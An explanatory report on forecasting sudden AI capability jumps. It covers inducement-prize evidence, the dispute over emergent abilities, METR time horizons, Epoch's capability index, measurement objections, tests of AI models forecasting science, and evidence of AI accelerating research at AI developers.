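If prizes themselves cause breakthroughs, a base rate drawn from prize contests would be too high for problems that have no prize. Economists have looked for this effect in historical records.

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for farm technology between 1839 and 1939. They found that prizes had a large effect on the number of entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and that medals mattered more than money.

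The society chose the categories for some awards by a fixed rotation, which left it little room to favor fields where invention was already speeding up. The increase in patents was especially clear for these awards, which is good evidence that the prizes caused some of it.

*Prizes, Publicity, and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) compares inventions shown at the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London. After the exhibition, American patenting grew by about 40% more in technologies that had won a prize than in those that had not. The judges rewarded finished inventions, so the prizes probably worked through publicity. The judges may also have been good at spotting fields that were about to grow anyway.

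Both studies suggest that prizes attract effort, but they measure entries and patents, not when somebody solves a hard problem. Farm machinery can improve in small, saleable steps, whereas a Moon landing brings in little money until it works. Teams competing for the Lunar X Prize still had to raise the money first.

### How sponsors choose their targets

Sponsors usually want a winner, so they look for a target that nobody has reached but that somebody might reach in a few years. They often ask experts first. DARPA, for example, inspected the teams' software before it set the difficulty of its robot trials. Choosing targets this way makes success more likely in prize contests than in hard problems generally, even if the prize itself has no effect.

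A made-up example shows how much sponsors' choice of problems can affect how often prize problems are solved. Suppose 5% of hard problems are within three years of a solution. Sponsors can't identify these with certainty, but they offer prizes for 60% of them and only 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 problems, they choose 30 of the 50 that are nearly solved and 95 of the other 950. Of the 125 prize problems, 30 are then solved within three years. That is 24%, almost five times the rate for hard problems in general.

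Fame adds a second selection effect. If people remember every success among those 125 prizes but only a quarter of the failures, they remember 30 successes and about 24 failures. Turnarounds then seem to happen more than half the time, although the true rate for hard problems is 5%.

Prize sponsors both overestimate and underestimate how fast a field will progress. XPRIZE thought a private Moon landing was closer than it was. It also underestimated progress in genome sequencing, and it cancelled its genome prize in 2013, seven years after announcing it, because companies were already making sequencing fast and cheap without the prize.

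AI benchmark designers choose their targets differently from prize organizers. They usually look for tasks that people find easy and current models fail, and they have no particular reason to want an early winner. The first score is therefore sure to be low, but it gives little indication of how close a solution is, so the rate for prizes may overestimate or underestimate the rate for a new benchmark.

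## Forecasting AI jumps from underlying measures

A forecaster can't use a base rate for contests to predict when a particular AI ability will arrive. In the desert races, the distance a vehicle drove between failures was a more useful number, and it rose for months before anyone finished. AI researchers now have several possible equivalents. Interest in them grew partly out of a dispute over whether language models gain abilities too suddenly to predict.

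### Sudden abilities and harsh scores

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, listed dozens of tasks on which language models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. They called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that apparent jumps in AI capability often come from the score a researcher chooses. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, and the test gives credit only when all five are correct. The model would solve about 3% of the sums at 50% accuracy per digit, 33% at 80%, and 77% at 95%. Steady improvement on individual digits would therefore look like a jump to someone who counted only solved sums.

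"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by how far each answer was from the right one, and most of the abruptness in its improvement with model size disappeared. Testing on more problems also showed that small models did slightly better than chance, although they had scored zero on a shorter test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

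This explains why many graphs look abrupt, but it doesn't make the next jump predictable. To predict a jump, someone has to find the graded measure beforehand, and nobody knows what would track progress in designing good experiments the way counting correct digits does in arithmetic.

Later attempts at prediction had mixed results. In 2023 OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate. This suits a chain of steps because the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances of completing each step, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. But OpenAI also described a task that involved judging past bets, where larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 suddenly did well.

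Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, which Schaeffer and a larger group explained in 2024. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%. The model now picks the wrong answer, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

Some jumps also remain abrupt when the scoring method changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models stayed near chance on several tests until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. The threshold remained when the researchers used graded scores.

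Forecasts about a year ahead have worked better for whole benchmarks than for single abilities. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues projected general ratings of AI models and converted them into benchmark scores. They expected the best AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) to solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified by the start of 2026. The actual figure was 80.9%.

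### How METR measures time horizons

The closest equivalent to miles per failure is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

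Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR wrote or collected 228 tasks, mostly in software, and hired engineers to attempt them, typically about four times per task. It averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable attempts and relied on an expert's figure. Each AI model then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

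log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and a and b are numbers METR estimates for each model. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%. Suppose a model has even odds of success on two-hour tasks, and its odds halve whenever the task length doubles. It then succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The table gives some of the results. The GPT-5 figure is from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the last two are from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

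| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Between the first and last rows, the horizon doubled about seven and a half times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. METR first estimated that it had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

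By 2026 the test had too few hard tasks to measure the best models precisely. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to the chart and warned that the test's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The original series ended with that addition.

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

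### How far to trust the horizons

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without treating METR's estimates of how long tasks take people as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those estimates were all too high or all too low by as much as people's times typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

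Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon reflects the same improvement in the model. They replaced METR's straight line relating task length to difficulty with a flexible curve, which better predicted results it had not been fitted to. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise in the horizon between 2 and 30 minutes may reflect only a small improvement in the model.

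In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* at arguments that larger training runs would bring very fast progress that year, which might have produced an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling every 135 days, but there had been no very large jump.

Cotra made the opposite error in January 2026, when she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she considered her forecast much too conservative. The original tasks could not have shown whether she was right, because they could only measure horizons up to 16 hours and most of her range was above that.

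### Does success fall exponentially with task length?

Toby Ord proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, which gives the same formula as the desert race, with minutes of human work in place of miles. Each AI model then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that this formula fit METR's early data reasonably well, even though it needs only one number per AI model and METR's curve needs two.

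The two curves are similar for short tasks but differ for long ones. The table compares them for a model with a two-hour horizon, using the made-up METR curve on which the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Task length | Constant risk (Ord) | METR's kind of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

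The choice of curve therefore matters a lot for forecasting when an AI will first complete a very long task. On Ord's curve, this model would need about 250 attempts on average to complete a 16-hour task, and on the other curve about nine.

METR's repeated runs are strong evidence against constant risk, the idea that a model fails through random slips at a constant rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If its risk of failure were constant, it would succeed six times in a row on at most 7% of those tasks. GPT-5 evidently could do some of the tasks but not others, so more attempts would not have helped with many of its failures.

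The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found also conflicts with a constant risk of failure. A model with a half-life of 10 minutes should complete 87% of 2-minute tasks but only 12.5% of 30-minute ones, whereas their curve implies similar success on both. Ord has since adopted a declining risk, which is hard to confirm because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve.

### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

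Time horizons mostly cover software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a broader measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both.

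The fit uses no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Benchmark scores can still rise quickly at this steady rate. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 8, one year's gain of 0.55 units would raise a score from 10% to 90%.

A forecaster needs to know the benchmark's difficulty to predict when that year will begin. But Ho and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates are poor and probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to the bottom. The method is therefore least reliable just before a turnaround.

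Ho and colleagues ran a backtest from the start of September 2024, deliberately choosing a hard date just before reasoning models appeared. The trend line slightly underestimated the following year's results, probably because companies introduced those models. The small error is encouraging, but this is only one test over one year.

The attempt to detect accelerations was less successful. In simulated data, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. If one case in ten had a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

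Epoch AI's current version of the scale uses larger numbers, and in September 2026 Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record that month with 169. Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on 9 November, a gain of five points in a period when the trend would have added two or three. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later. The late 2026 models were ahead of the trend, but close enough to it that the trend was still of some use.

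### Objections and replies

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records could not support such forecasts. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, too few to show much about how one depends on the other.

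Some of this shortage may come from Costa's sample. It lists no time horizon for any of its 35 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, although METR's log has measurements of several, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The missing data on computing power are a more serious problem, because the sample has no estimate for any closed model released in 2026, and those include the most capable models.

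Tests also change while forecasters are using them. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's tasks. Doubling on the old version corresponded to multiplying by about 2.3 on the new one, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to less than six months without any change in the models. With only seven models, the factor could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that linking the versions reliably would require testing about 31 models on both. Ho and colleagues' scale depends less on any single test, but it also needs enough models tested on both old and new benchmarks.

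Selective reporting is harder to correct. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and as of May 2026 it had skipped Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. AI companies can also choose which scores to advertise. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR, so an error in METR's tasks would affect most of them. Some omissions don't affect a trend in record scores, because leaving out a model that scored below the record doesn't change it.

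Differences in test setup can affect scores as much as differences between models, as the two published ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show. Many of the results that Ho and colleagues merged came from outside sources with different setups. Testing every model the same way would remove that source of error, but it could also understate the ability of a model that needs a different setup to do well. Publishing both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does, at least shows how much the setup affects the result.

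Even a perfect forecast of an index wouldn't show which ability will arrive next. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at fixing software than their general capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, attempted tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

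Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) makes a similar objection to time horizons. He calculates that at 80% reliability, extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, it would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also reports that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. If that continued, the delay would grow every year.

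In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its time-horizon method to self-driving, computer use and other fields. It describes the trends as similarly exponential, though the horizons differ greatly. The software trend may therefore be a fair guide to how fast other abilities improve, but not to when any of them becomes useful.

Costa does not recommend giving up on forecasts. In the audit, forecasters state exactly what they are predicting, the full test setup, which version of the test they use, and how it connects to earlier versions. They also state which measurements exist for the same models, how independent their sources are, and how they will score the forecast. Cotra's January forecast had a clear date and probabilities, but such a check would have revealed that METR's tasks could not measure the outcome.

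### Can AI models forecast research?

AI models have read far more of the scientific literature than any person, so they might notice signs of progress that people miss. In May 2026, Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, in AI and seven other groups of fields. They wrote as many as four kinds of question about each advance: whether it would happen by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, how to achieve it, and when it would appear. Some of the yes-or-no questions described altered results that had not happened.

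The table gives scores on advances that appeared after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Whether (guessing: 50%) | Which method (guessing: 25%) | How (out of 10) | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 26 months late |
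| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4 months late |

The models were good at recognising a promising method but no better than a coin toss at predicting whether it would work in time. Giving them search results from before the cutoff helped only somewhat. In the same study, the models also predicted when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. It did so the next month, earlier than any of them had predicted.

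The late dates are partly a selection effect. Apart from a few open questions like the one about OSWorld, the study's date questions covered only advances that had already appeared by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of several advances equal chances of arriving in 2025, 2027 or 2029, and names 2027 for each. If the test includes only the advances that arrived in 2025, the forecaster looks two years late every time. The yes-or-no scores are better evidence of weak forecasting, because those questions included results that never happened.

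One study asked people and GPT-4o yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, giving both the same background information. People answered 73% correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But many of the events had already happened when the people answered. The researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, which may not have removed every hint. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the study doesn't show how well the leading models of December 2026 would do.

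### What developers can see

AI developers have private data, as the Stanford team did with its mileage log. They can test models months before release, watch scores change during training and try ideas on small models first. They also know how much computing power they used, which ideas failed and how much of their research AI is doing.

Outsiders got a partial view of this in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company. Its main finding, as Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, on an internal version of Epoch's index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3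 to 3 times for this speed-up. METR attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI's own contribution to research.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that AI must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. She raised this to about ten times because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimated about twelve times. Such estimates can be far off. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%.

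Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. The remaining evidence still changed some forecasts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, so he expected that research to be fully automated sooner.

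Most disclosure is voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A few governments have begun to turn such practices into law. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These reports go to officials, so they may not help public forecasters.

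In the public filing that securities law required for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which it defines as AI doubling the earlier pace. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed that threshold.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump, and they think developers are best placed to track it. They suggest that the industry agree on common measurements, or that governments arrange for companies to share them, because a company that publishes its measurements when others don't may help its rivals or attract regulators.
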